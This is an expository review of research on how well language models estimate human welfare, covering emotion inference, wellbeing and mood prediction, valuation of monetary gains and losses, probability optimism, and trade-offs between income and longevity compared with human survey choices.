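In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) hid the emotion words in 33,679 Reddit posts whose writers had named their own feelings, then had 14 language models fill in the blanks. The models seldom found the exact word. An exact match is too strict a test for estimating welfare, since being "afraid" is about as unpleasant as being "scared". The researchers therefore also broke each word down into eight basic emotions. Some models did better by that measure, but even in the best settings they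 sometimes missed cues in the post that the writer's own word reflected.

Onlookers also disagree with the people they judge in other settings. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer service chats labelled their own emotions, and outside readers labelled the same messages. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested a model that described users' emotions as a robot handed them objects. The model's descriptions had a similarity of 0.86 to onlookers' descriptions and 0.69 to the users' own, although the two figures come from separate studies.

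In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) measured how much accuracy several models lost when trained on listeners' labels of speakers' emotions and tested on speakers' own ratings. The training data were podcast clips, and the test data were recordings of people who talked for about two minutes and rated their feelings straight afterwards. The study's measure, concordance correlation, is like ordinary correlation but falls if the estimates have the wrong average or spread. The two text models scored about 0.63 against listeners' labels of how positive the speaker felt and 0.31 against speakers' own ratings. Agreement with speakers on how calm or excited they felt was close to zero. Listeners agreed with speakers at only 0.30 to 0.35 on positivity and not at all on excitement, so the models matched speakers' ratings about as well as listeners did.

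In a second set of recordings, listeners and speakers agreed much more closely, at 0.78 for positivity. These speakers were acting, and they rated their feelings after watching themselves on video, so they were partly onlookers too. A model can therefore appear better at reading feelings just because people reported their feelings later.

El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate how much each recording's content mattered to the speaker. The most encouraging result is that the model's estimates of positivity correlated with the speakers' own at 0.8 for the recordings it rated most significant, compared with about zero for the least significant. Models may be most accurate about the things people care about most, or the correlation may be higher because significant events can be very good or very bad, and a wider range of feelings raises a correlation even if the errors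 are no smaller. The researchers found that significance was unrelated to positivity, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because very good and very bad events would cancel out in that check.

### Scores from people's own words

A model does better when people write directly about their wellbeing. In *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, participants described how satisfied they were with their lives and how much autonomy they had, and filled in standard questionnaires. GPT-4's estimates from the descriptions correlated 0.75 with the life-satisfaction scores but only 0.49 with the autonomy scores. The study used life satisfaction to represent a pleasant life and autonomy to represent a meaningful one. People described satisfaction in similar terms, mostly positive emotions and social life, but their descriptions of autonomy varied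 more from person to person.

A system that rewarded what a model can infer from text would therefore capture pleasantness better than meaning. If the new job gave the woman more say over her work but less time with friends, the model might detect the loss more reliably than the gain. But autonomy is only one part of a meaningful life, so the result may not hold for other parts, such as purpose.

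The correlation of 0.75 is probably higher than any model could achieve from a survey profile, but the participants had already assessed their lives in words, and the model only had to turn that assessment into a number. Everyday writing contains less information about life satisfaction. In *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017) predicted life satisfaction from Facebook posts with a correlation of 0.36, though with much older methods.

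For an assistant that follows one person over time, the more useful test is whether a model can tell that person's good days from bad ones. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied 11 employees of a Japanese electronics company who wrote a few lines about each workday and rated their happiness that day from 0 to 10. They tested a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, without giving it any examples. They also tested BERT, an older kind of language model, after training it on 1,725 reports from another company.

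For seven of the ten employees whose ratings varied, the correlation between their ratings and Llama's estimates was above 0.6. It reached 0.81 for one employee but was −0.05 for another, who often began with the phrase "A nice day that..." no matter how they rated the day. A different employee rated every day 8, while the models' estimates went up and down.

The models were much worse at judging how happy employees were than at judging when their happiness rose or fell. Hayashi and colleagues report that the root mean squared error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, averaged 1.87 points for BERT and 2.07 for Llama. Guessing each employee's own average every day would have been more accurate, though it requires knowing that average. The error of this guess equals the standard deviation of the employee's ratings, which averaged 1.46 points.

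A few ratings from the person could supply the information the models lack. For the employee whose ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with Llama's estimates, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.63. Rescaling the estimates to fit those ratings would reduce the error to 1.63 × √(1 − 0.81²), or 0.96 points.

*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports this. It used texts in which American service workers described how they felt and rated how pleasant the feeling was from 0 to 4. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B estimated these ratings after seeing 15 earlier texts and ratings, either from the same worker or from other people. Using the worker's own examples hardly changed the correlation, which rose from 0.63 to 0.65, but it reduced the mean absolute error from 0.69 to 0.59. In the final test, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.67, compared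 with 0.56 for a simpler formula based on BERT.

Hryhoryeva and colleagues had noticed in early trials that the model favoured strong ratings, so they told it to choose the weakest one the text supported. Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain*, found a similar tendency when GPT-4 rated accounts of chronic pain by 43 people with fibromyalgia. It rated pain and disability slightly higher than experts who had read the same accounts, even though the prompt included a warning against inflated ratings. Its ratings also varied less than the experts' and correlated 0.43 to 0.49 with the patients' own answers to a questionnaire on how the illness affected them. Together with the overestimates for anxiety and rage, the higher pain ratings suggest that models tend to read suffering as more intense than it is. However, the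 pain ratings were judged against the experts' ratings, which could be too low.

### What a rating on a scale leaves out

All these tests treat a person's rating as the best available measure of how they are doing. *For living well, behaviors and circumstances matter just as much* (Hobbs and Ong, 2023) gives a reason to want a second measure. In ordinary surveys, people's ratings of their wellbeing are much more closely related to their personality than to their circumstances. But people usually rate their own personality too, so the link could partly reflect how they use rating scales.

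Hobbs and Ong took 1,044 Americans' written answers to the question "What do you do to make life go well?" and had a 2019 language model score how much each was about thriving, struggling or suffering. These scores were much less closely related to personality than multiple-choice measures of wellbeing were, but about as closely related to health, wealth, family circumstances and the risk of dying in the following years. Random error in the text scores can't by itself explain the weaker link with personality, because it would have weakened the link with circumstances just as much. But the question asks what people do, so the answers may reflect habits and circumstances more than feelings.

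If Hobbs and Ong are right, the estimates of a model trained to reproduce people's ratings would reflect their answering habits as well as their welfare. This would distort comparisons between people more than comparisons of one person over time, since a person's way of using the scale probably changes slowly. Scoring text can introduce other distortions. The 2019 model treated mentions of religion as a sign of lower wellbeing, perhaps because people often write about prayer in a crisis. Human raters, who knew what question the respondents were answering, did not treat religion as a negative sign.

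### Forecasting feelings that have not happened yet

If the woman kept a diary in the new job, a model could probably infer from it whether her weeks were getting better or worse, but no such diary exists before she accepts the offer.

Hryhoryeva and colleagues tested whether systems could predict how much the same service workers' ratings would change at the next entry, using each worker's earlier texts and ratings. For pleasantness, GPT-OSS 120B's best predictions correlated 0.47 with the actual changes. A formula that used only the latest rating reached 0.52, although its average error was slightly larger (0.99 points compared with 0.93). Adding information from the text made the formula much worse, and the researchers' own best system did not use text.

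The formula's success takes no insight into the worker's life. Suppose ratings vary around a steady average, and ρ is the correlation between one rating and the next. The correlation between the latest rating and the coming change is then

−√((1 − ρ)/2).

If successive mood ratings are unrelated, the correlation between a rating and the change that follows it is −0.71. Someone can therefore score 0.71 by predicting only that good days will be followed by worse ones and bad days by better ones. Any claim that a model forecasts changes in mood has to be compared with this baseline.

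The task also differs from advising someone about a job, where the adviser knows what the decision is and has to predict its effect. The model had to predict the service workers' ordinary ups and downs without being told what would happen to them before their next entry. A model could do poorly at this task and still correctly predict that a long commute would wear someone down.

No published study appears to have given language models and people the same forecasting task and scored both against what people later felt. People's forecasts and later feelings are easy to collect. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, people who expected to feel 10 points more positive than usual the next day felt about 2.6 points more positive on average. The closest design is in a student thesis by Liepelt, who asked participants five times a day for two weeks how they felt and how they expected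 to feel. Liepelt compared their forecasts three and six hours ahead with those of a Kalman filter, a statistical method that updates a running estimate with each new rating. People's forecasts were less accurate at six hours than at three. Researchers could add a language model to this comparison if participants also wrote a few lines about what they expected to happen.

For larger decisions, researchers could ask people who are about to move house or change jobs to describe the change and forecast their life satisfaction a year later. A model would make a forecast from the same description and the person's current rating. Comparing both forecasts with the person's actual rating a year later would show whether the model's errors are smaller than the person's, and whether combining the two forecasts is more accurate than using either alone. Combining them could help even if the model were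 the worse forecaster, because the person knows more about herself and the model has been trained on text about many people who made similar changes.

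## Rating how gains and losses of money would feel

Money is convenient for testing how a model judges feelings because amounts are numbers, so researchers can measure how fast the rated feeling grows with the amount. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In each prompt, the model was about to pick one of two shapes, one of which would bring the stated gain or loss while the other would change nothing.

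The models answered in the first person, as participants in the game, so their ratings are not predictions of how a user would feel. A model might give different ratings for a specific person with a specific salary, which Marks and Vollberg leave to later research to test. Their results show how models turn amounts of money into ratings of feeling, and how much those ratings depend on how the question is asked.

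### How the ratings grow with the amount

Marks and Vollberg fitted the ratings with a power function:

rating = b × amount^p.

Here b is the rating of £1, and p determines how quickly the rating rises as the amount increases. If p is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. If p is below 1, each extra pound adds less than the one before, which psychologists call *diminishing sensitivity*. If p is 0.5, for example, the amount has to quadruple for the rating to double. Losses have negative ratings, with their own values of b and p.

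When each amount came in a separate prompt, the nine models trained as assistants had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was among the lowest. On its fitted curve, a gain of 20 pence rates about 24 on a 100-point scale, and a gain of £12, sixty times as much, rates about 27.

Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts one after another with their earlier ratings in view and, separately, as a whole list in a single answer. The ratings below come from the fitted curves for gains.

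| Model | How it saw the amounts | p | £2 gain | £12 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Alone | 0.16 | 30 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | With earlier ratings | 0.34 | 26 | 48 |
| GPT-5 nano | All together | 0.98 | 3 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Alone | 0.20 | 21 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | With earlier ratings | 0.56 | 16 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All together | 0.96 | 9 | 50 |

When models could see the whole list, the exponents for gains and losses ran from 0.87 to 0.98, so the curves were close to straight lines. A second experiment, about percentage changes in a share price, had the same result. Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model that can see other amounts spreads its ratings across the range. Kimi's curve fits this explanation, since the largest gain on the list gets the highest possible rating. If so, £12 would probably have scored much lower on a list that went up to £1,000, and the rating would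 depend more on a sum's place on the list than on how anyone would feel about it. The experiments didn't vary the largest amount, so this is untested.

### Gains that outweigh losses

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. It is a central part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. The standard estimate is that people choose as if a loss counted 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Ignoring diminishing sensitivity, a person with that level of loss aversion would risk losing £10 on a coin flip only if they could win at least £22.50.

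By contrast, eight of the nine assistants rated a gain more strongly than an equal loss at every amount tested, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so above about £2. Training on human approval may be one cause, since it may favour cheerful language, but a version of Llama without this training showed the same pattern, rating a £5 gain at 41 and a £5 loss at −32. Marks and Vollberg think the text that models learn from may be responsible, because people use positive words more often than negative ones. They treat this as preliminary because they tested only one model without approval training, and used slightly different prompts for it.

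*Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016) reports the human version of the experiment. Fifty-six volunteers in London played for real money over the same range of amounts, and rated both how they expected to feel and how they felt afterwards. Gains and losses affected their feelings equally. Loss aversion appeared only when they chose between gambles, because they then gave more weight to their feelings about the possible loss. A model that rates gains and losses equally would therefore match people's feelings about small sums. It might not match their feelings about larger sums, because the paper cites a study with imaginary stakes of $200 in which losses affected feelings more than gains did.

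When the models made their own choices, the preference for gains largely disappeared, and loss aversion was weak. A loss counted between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as a gain, depending on the model. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that reasoning versions of Qwen3 weighted losses and gains about equally, while *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that some models weighted losses more than gains and others weighted them less.

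A model's ratings can differ greatly from its choices. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of up to £2 an average rating of about 38, and losses of £6 or more about −26. If we treat those ratings as welfare, a coin toss between winning £1 and losing £12 scores (38 − 26)/2, or +6, so an assistant that maximised them would recommend it. When Gemini chose for itself, it took gambles with the worse expected value at most 10 percent of the time. A developer who checked only the model's choices would see sensible behaviour and could still end up with a very bad reward.

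### When the wording decides the policy

Suppose a programme can give £2 to each of six people or £12 to one person. If we add up the ratings, b cancels out, and the six small gains are better than the large one by a factor of

6 × 2^p / 12^p = 6^(1 − p).

The six small gains count as 4.3 times as good when p is 0.18, midway between the two models' exponents for gains rated alone, and 1.1 times as good when p is 0.95, close to the exponents for amounts rated together.

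Both answers favour sharing the money, but the second only slightly. Now suppose the cost of making six payments leaves each person with only £1. The factor becomes 6/12^p, which is 3.8 when p is 0.18 and 0.57 when p is 0.95. The same model would recommend sharing the money if it rated the amounts separately and giving it all to one person if it saw them in a list, even though the people and the money are the same.

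The volunteers' exponents were 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for experienced ones. The difference is a form of impact bias, and it grew with the amount at stake. These exponents make six gains of £2 respectively 2.4 and 2.8 times as good as one of £12, and even the six gains of £1 are better than the single £12. Neither of the models' two extremes is close to this. The volunteers rated amounts one after another, so the fairest comparison is with models that had access to their earlier ratings. Those models' exponents for gains and losses ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. On average they match the volunteers' exponents well, but the curves from repeated runs of the same model ranged from almost a straight line to almost a flat step.

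All of this concerns how people feel just after a small win. Evaluating a real policy would also require counting what the money buys. Adding up ratings assumes that a rating of 30 reflects the same feeling in one person as in another.

### Which way of asking is closer to experience

Psychologists call rating each outcome alone *separate evaluation* and rating several side by side *joint evaluation*. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people usually predict and choose in joint evaluation but experience the result in something closer to separate evaluation. For example, someone choosing a house compares the ceilings and kitchens of several houses, but then lives in only one of them.

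In one of their studies, 249 students imagined having published a book of their own poems. Some compared four possible sales figures, and others saw only one. They rated how happy they would be from 1 to 9:

| Copies sold | Comparing all four | Seeing only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw only one figure knew that some sales were better than none but were almost indifferent to the number sold. Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparison exaggerates differences of degree, such as 80 copies versus 160, but usually not differences in kind, such as some sales versus none. Their curve for separate evaluation is much like the models' curves for amounts rated alone, steep near zero and flat afterwards.

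Another study used real outcomes. Students in China could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of those who compared the two options, 65 percent chose the failure and the larger chocolate. But other students got one option without knowing about the other, and rated how they felt on a scale from −4 to +4. Those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71, and those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41. The size of the chocolate made no measurable difference to how much they enjoyed it. Most relevant to an AI adviser, 65 percent also chose the failure for other students when told to pick whatever would make those students happiest.

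The evidence is less solid than these figures suggest. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people, but not the chocolate experiment. The poem experiment gave the same result as before. The other, in which people did a short task with pleasant or unpleasant words, did not consistently give the same result.

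If Hsee and Zhang are right, an assistant advising the woman with the job offer should rate each job in a separate prompt. The two salaries differ only in degree, so comparing them would exaggerate how much better the higher one will feel. Her commute is harder to classify. Hsee and Zhang treat walking to work and driving for an hour as different in kind, but a fifteen-minute trip and an hour's drive could differ in degree or in kind, depending on how long a commute she considers tolerable.

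Separate evaluation also has a serious weakness, because some quantities matter whether or not anyone notices them. A flat curve may describe how one person feels about a bonus, but it would be badly wrong for the number of people a policy helps or the number of years an illness lasts. Asking about the amounts together is better for those quantities.

Separate ratings are also more sensitive when people are familiar with the scale. When Hsee and Zhang replaced the sales figures with a professor's grades from A to D, the two ways of asking gave nearly identical results, because students already know how good a B is. Telling a model what people in the woman's field usually earn might similarly make its separate ratings more sensitive to her salary, though nobody seems to have tried it.

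Economists can detect ratings that ignore quantity, even when no true value is available, by checking whether people would pay more for a larger amount of the same good. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a survey on the value of cleaner water. The two newest passed this test and matched every other prediction of economic theory that the researchers could score, while two older models failed the most basic prediction for a household earning $75,000. Passing shows that a model responds to quantity in the right direction, but not that the response is the right size.

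### Optimism in the probabilities

Most decisions also have uncertain results. If the new job either works out or doesn't, its expected welfare is

P(works out) × welfare if it does + P(doesn't) × welfare if it doesn't.

If a model overestimates the first probability by t and underestimates the second by t, it will overestimate expected welfare by t times the difference between the two welfare levels.

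In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested 16 models for such a tilt. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probabilities of success and failure, which should add up to 100 percent. For 14 models, the sum exceeded 100 by an average of 4.2 to 16.6 points, and Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sum fell short by 5.1 and 7.7 points.

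But a sum above 100 doesn't necessarily show optimism. GPT-5.4 mini gave success an average of 57 percent and failure 56 percent, so it overstated both about equally. Of the five "optimistic" models for which Cho and Koshiyama report the two figures separately, three rated failure likelier than success. By the same measure, a model that gives a start-up a 70 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of failure counts as pessimistic. Models may instead overrate or underrate whichever outcome the question names. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), systems gave separate probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which could apply. These added up to 114 percent in one system and 71 percent in another.

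Such inconsistency can still change a recommendation. Suppose the woman's life satisfaction would be 8 if the job works out and 5 if it doesn't, the chances are even, and staying put would give her 6.6. The new job's expected score is 6.5, so she should narrowly turn it down. With GPT-5.4 mini's average figures, the result depends on the question:

- Asking only about success gives 0.57 × 8 + 0.43 × 5, or 6.7, and the assistant recommends the job.
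- Asking only about failure gives 0.44 × 8 + 0.56 × 5, or 6.3, and it recommends staying.
- Using both answers as they stand gives 0.57 × 8 + 0.56 × 5, or 7.4, because the probabilities add up to 113 percent.

Dividing both probabilities by their sum brings the estimate back to 6.5. This correction works here because the model had inflated both probabilities by about the same amount. It would not change the estimate of a model that gave success a 60 percent chance and failure a 40 percent chance when the true chances were even.

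Finding that kind of error requires comparing estimates with real outcomes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known answers. The models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Newer models may well do better, and "yes" often isn't the good outcome. The models' errors also had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging their forecasts would remove little of the bias.

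Models do not lean towards good news in every task. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), strong evidence that a patient was getting worse moved models' risk estimates by about 20 points more than equally strong evidence of improvement. In a small trial by Cho and Koshiyama, seven models rated how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting, and six leaned towards caution. A correction for optimism learned from one kind of question could therefore make estimates worse on another. Where the odds are known, supplying them seems safer, because all the models repeated the probability correctly when a scenario stated it.

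## Choosing between whole lives

A new job changes several parts of a life at once, so an adviser has to weigh more money against less sleep or fewer evenings with friends. Researchers can learn how people make these trade-offs by asking them to choose between whole lives. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave the same pairs of life stories to a broad sample of Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

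They started with 28 template stories, half about women and half about men. Each describes a person's life in a few paragraphs, including their work, family, hobbies and cause of death. In one, a woman from Tennessee tours with her brothers' folk band, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

The researchers then randomized some of the facts. The age at death was between 60 and 90, and household income was between two-thirds and four-thirds of a typical figure for the person's occupation. The year of death, and with it the year of birth, also varied. Each pair had a 25 percent chance of including a sentence about hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours, in one of its stories, and a separate 25 percent chance of including a sentence about good health before the final illness. After weighting the sample to resemble the adult population, the researchers had 29,748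 choices from 2,907 people.

GPT-5.4 made its choices before the researchers published any results from the survey, so it could not have learned those results in training. The survey's registration, *Living Large or Long* (Chandra and Schwartzstein, 2025), was already public, but it describes only the survey's purpose and design. The model could still have drawn on older research about the same trade-off. As the registration explains, economists usually estimate the value of an extra year of life from the higher pay in slightly more dangerous jobs.

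### From choices to a rate of exchange

Because the researchers set income and age at death at random, they could separate the effects of both from everything else in a story. They estimated how much each one changes the probability that someone chooses a life:

change in probability = β_Y × (difference in log income) + β_L × (difference in log age at death) + other terms.

The other terms cover the remaining random facts, the order of the stories and the 28 templates. The ratio β_L/β_Y is the exchange rate between years and income. Random answers don't distort this ratio, because they shrink both coefficients by the same proportion.

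The study reports the models' rates only relative to people's, so an example needs an invented human rate. Suppose β_L is 0.8 and β_Y is 0.2. The ratio is 4, so living 1 percent longer is worth about as much as having 4 percent more income. Someone who would live to 80 on $60,000 a year would then be equally happy to choose a life that lasted to 81 on

$60,000 × (80/81)⁴ ≈ $57,100.

In the example, people would give up about $2,900 of income every year to live one year longer. GPT-5.4's choices implied a rate 44 percent higher than people's when it answered with a single letter, and 126 percent higher when it reasoned first. Those rates correspond to about $4,200 and $6,400 a year.

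The single-letter answers gave hardship at work 32 percent less weight than people did, and the reasoned answers gave it 75 percent more. The single-letter valuations of longevity and hardship were both within 50 percent of the human ones, and neither difference was significant. But the estimates are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for longevity runs from about 2 percent below the human value to 91 percent above it.

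The survey shows much less about good health and year of birth, because people's choices responded so weakly to both that neither effect was distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.4 responded about four times as strongly as people did to the sentence about good health, but that ratio means little because people's true response might be zero.

Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimated how much income each template was worth compared with the average story. This value covers everything they did not vary separately, such as marriage, career and community. When GPT-5.4 answered with a single letter, its values rose one for one with people's and accounted for 84 percent of the variation between templates. With reasoning, the slope was 1.28 and its values accounted for 58 percent of the variation.

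### Noise, disagreement and accuracy

Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66 percent of the time when it answered directly and 68 percent when it reasoned first, which correspond to correlations of 0.33 and 0.36. The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

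That could happen because people answer carelessly or because their tastes differ. To separate these explanations, the researchers showed people one of the same pairs again about four weeks later. People repeated their choice 74 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.49. Suppose a person answers at random with probability ν and otherwise follows a stable preference. The correlation between their two answers is then (1 − ν)², so

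ν = 1 − √0.489 ≈ 0.30.

People behaved as if they answered at random 30 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.4 when it answered directly and 6 percent when it used reasoning.

Two people agree less often than one person agrees with themselves when asked again, so some of the disagreement between people comes from different preferences rather than inconsistent answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, for an average pair of lives, 80 percent of people truly prefer one and 20 percent prefer the other.

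Now let λ be the probability that the model correctly infers which life the majority prefers. If it fails, it is assumed to pick a life at random and stick with it. The correlation between the model's choice and a person's is

λ × (1 − ν_person) × (1 − ν_model) × (majority share − minority share).

For direct answers, this gives λ = 0.326 / (0.699 × 0.912 × 0.592) = 0.86. With reasoning, λ is 0.92. Since a random pick is right half the time, these figures imply that GPT-5.4's settled choice matches the majority in about 93 percent of pairs when it answers directly and 96 percent when it reasons. The margins of error are wide enough that both estimates of λ are compatible with 70 percent and with 100 percent.

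Even a model that always predicted the majority's preference would match a particular person's answers only about 69 percent of the time. A model that always predicted that person's own preference could reach 85 percent, with the remaining mismatches due to randomness in the answers. The researchers tried to close this gap by giving GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with their answers to eight questions on subjects such as risk and the importance of a long life. The correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when GPT-5.4 answered directly, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it used reasoning. GPT-5.4 may be good at predicting which job most Americans would choose, but the study gives little reason to think it could predict a particular person's choice.

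### Good predictions, wrong prices

The researchers repeated the test with six older or smaller OpenAI models. This table gives some of the results, with valuations expressed as the difference from people's:

| Model | Correlation with a person's choice | Value of longevity | Cost of hardship at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.36 | +126% | +75% |
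| o3 | 0.36 | +42% | +76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | −72% | +34% |

GPT-4o predicted people's choices less well than GPT-5.4 but came closest to matching how they trade one good against another. This is partly because it answered at random about 23 percent of the time, which lowers its agreement with people without changing the ratio of its weights. Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions but made its trade-offs less like people's. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to a story's most striking features, whereas trading income against years of life depends more on intuition. A developer who chose a model by how well it predicts choices could therefore pick one that misjudges how much of one good people would give up for another.

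When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its bias towards one position on the page was about five times as strong as people's, and in the opposite direction. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the answers would remove most of this bias.

The amounts models would pay for other goods are sometimes much further from what people would pay. In Alexander and Kling's survey on cleaner water, Claude Sonnet 5 would pay $1,155 for a one-level improvement in the local watershed and GPT-5.6 Terra would pay $1,623, compared with an average of $316 for people in an earlier study. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that models choosing travel options would also generally pay more than people do, though particular prompts could change the amounts.

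Travel time is an exception. According to *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025), GPT-4o's price for an hour of travel fell within a plausible human range of $6.02 to $10.56. At those rates, the woman's extra hour and a half of driving each working day would take $9 to $16 worth of her time. But that range is lower than most estimates, and GPT-4o barely distinguished commuting from business travel.

### Choosing a life and being happy in it

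All of these prices describe decision utility, and most come from imaginary choices. Nobody lived the lives in the stories, so nobody could report how those lives felt or how satisfied they were with them. The prices are evidence about welfare only if people tend to choose what is good for them.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, compared people's choices with their own predictions of happiness. They gave 2,699 Americans short scenarios with two options. They asked some people which option they would choose, some which would make them happier or more satisfied, and some both questions. For people asked both, the answers matched 83 percent of the time on average, and the mismatches mostly ran in one direction.

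One scenario offered students a choice between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed 6. Among those who expected a difference in happiness, 52 percent thought the job with more sleep would make them happier, but 69 percent would choose the better-paid one. The gap arises because 23 percent would take the money despite expecting to be happier with more sleep, while only 1 percent would take the sleep despite expecting to be happier with the money. A model that correctly predicted the majority's choice and recommended it would therefore recommend the job that most of these students expected to make them less happy.

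The same tendency appeared in all seven scenarios that set money against something else. In one, patients in a doctor's waiting room chose between low rent and a short commute. Eleven percent expected to be happier with the short commute but chose the low rent, and 5 percent did the opposite. If money counts for more in choices than in happiness, prices based on choices will understate how much extra income it takes to match the happiness the other good brings. An assistant that used such prices to try to make the woman happy would recommend the distant, better-paid job too often.

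It is harder to say whether the people who took the money were making a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues accounted for predicted happiness and found that choices still depended on sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. A desire theorist could count most of these as part of the person's own welfare. *What Do People Want?* uses stated choices to estimate the value of many aspects of wellbeing, and suggests that theories of wellbeing may give too much weight to happiness and life satisfaction and too little to concrete things such as family.

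The students were also only predicting how happy each job would make them, and people often misjudge how long a change will affect them. When choosing, they may have rightly suspected that they would get used to sleeping less, or they may have overrated money. Researchers would have to follow people into the jobs they took to find out. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty about their models, which may have learned people's biases along with their preferences. They propose testing models on decisions where researchers already know the best answer and the errors people usually make.

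### Using choices to weight feelings

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (*Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, 2024) argue that neither choices nor overall ratings of happiness are enough to measure welfare. Choices can mislead because choosing itself produces feelings. In their example, Norma would love to receive all of a sum of money but would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing, so she splits it equally whenever the decision is hers. Someone who learned only from her choices would conclude that an equal split is best for her, even though she would be happier if someone else gave her everything.

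A different problem with overall ratings is that the question's wording determines how people combine their feelings. Suppose someone rates their hunger at 3 and their tiredness at 6, where higher numbers are better. If a question about "happiness" leads them to count hunger twice as heavily as tiredness, they will report 4. If a question about "satisfaction" leads them to do the reverse, they will report 5. Bernheim and colleagues see no reason to treat either word's weights as correct.

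Their solution is to ask people about separate feelings and use their choices to work out how much each feeling matters. Suppose Norma's choices show that her welfare equals her financial satisfaction minus twice her guilt. If she kept everything, her satisfaction would be 8 and her guilt 3, so her welfare would be 2. If she split equally, her satisfaction would be 4 and she would feel no guilt, so her welfare would be 4. She therefore splits. If someone else decided to give her everything, her satisfaction would be 8 and she would feel no guilt, so her welfare would be 8. Researchers can identify this as her best outcome without observing her choose it.

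In a test of the approach, 2,740 people divided money with a partner or had a computer divide it for them. They then rated seven feelings and judgements, including guilt, pride, fairness and happiness. Combining these ratings, with weights based on people's choices, ranked outcomes differently from happiness or satisfaction alone. In the main version, people were better off with a given division when the computer chose it than when they did, and the difference was larger for unequal divisions. Studying only their choices would therefore overstate how much they gained from dividing the money equally.

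This matters for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf, because its position is closer to the computer's than to the person's. A language model could predict the separate feelings each outcome would bring, and researchers could check those predictions against people's reports. People's choices could supply the weights. Errors in either the predictions or the choices would still affect the result. If people overestimate how guilty they will feel, the weights inferred from their choices will be wrong, and so will any welfare score that uses them. The method also assumes that only experiences matter, which excludes desire theories on which someone can be worse off without ever finding out.

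### A model's own preferences

In the life-story study, researchers told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American and treated its answers as predictions about Americans. Without an assigned role, a model's answers to the same question would express its own preferences, if it has any. Both kinds of answer are a single letter, and the same mathematics can turn either into a utility function, but only the predictions can be checked against what people say.

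*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied models' own preferences. Each of 23 models saw pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving $5,000 or physicists discovering a new particle, and had to answer "A" or "B" when asked which state of the world it would prefer. Larger models' choices fitted a single utility function better, and in the largest models fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

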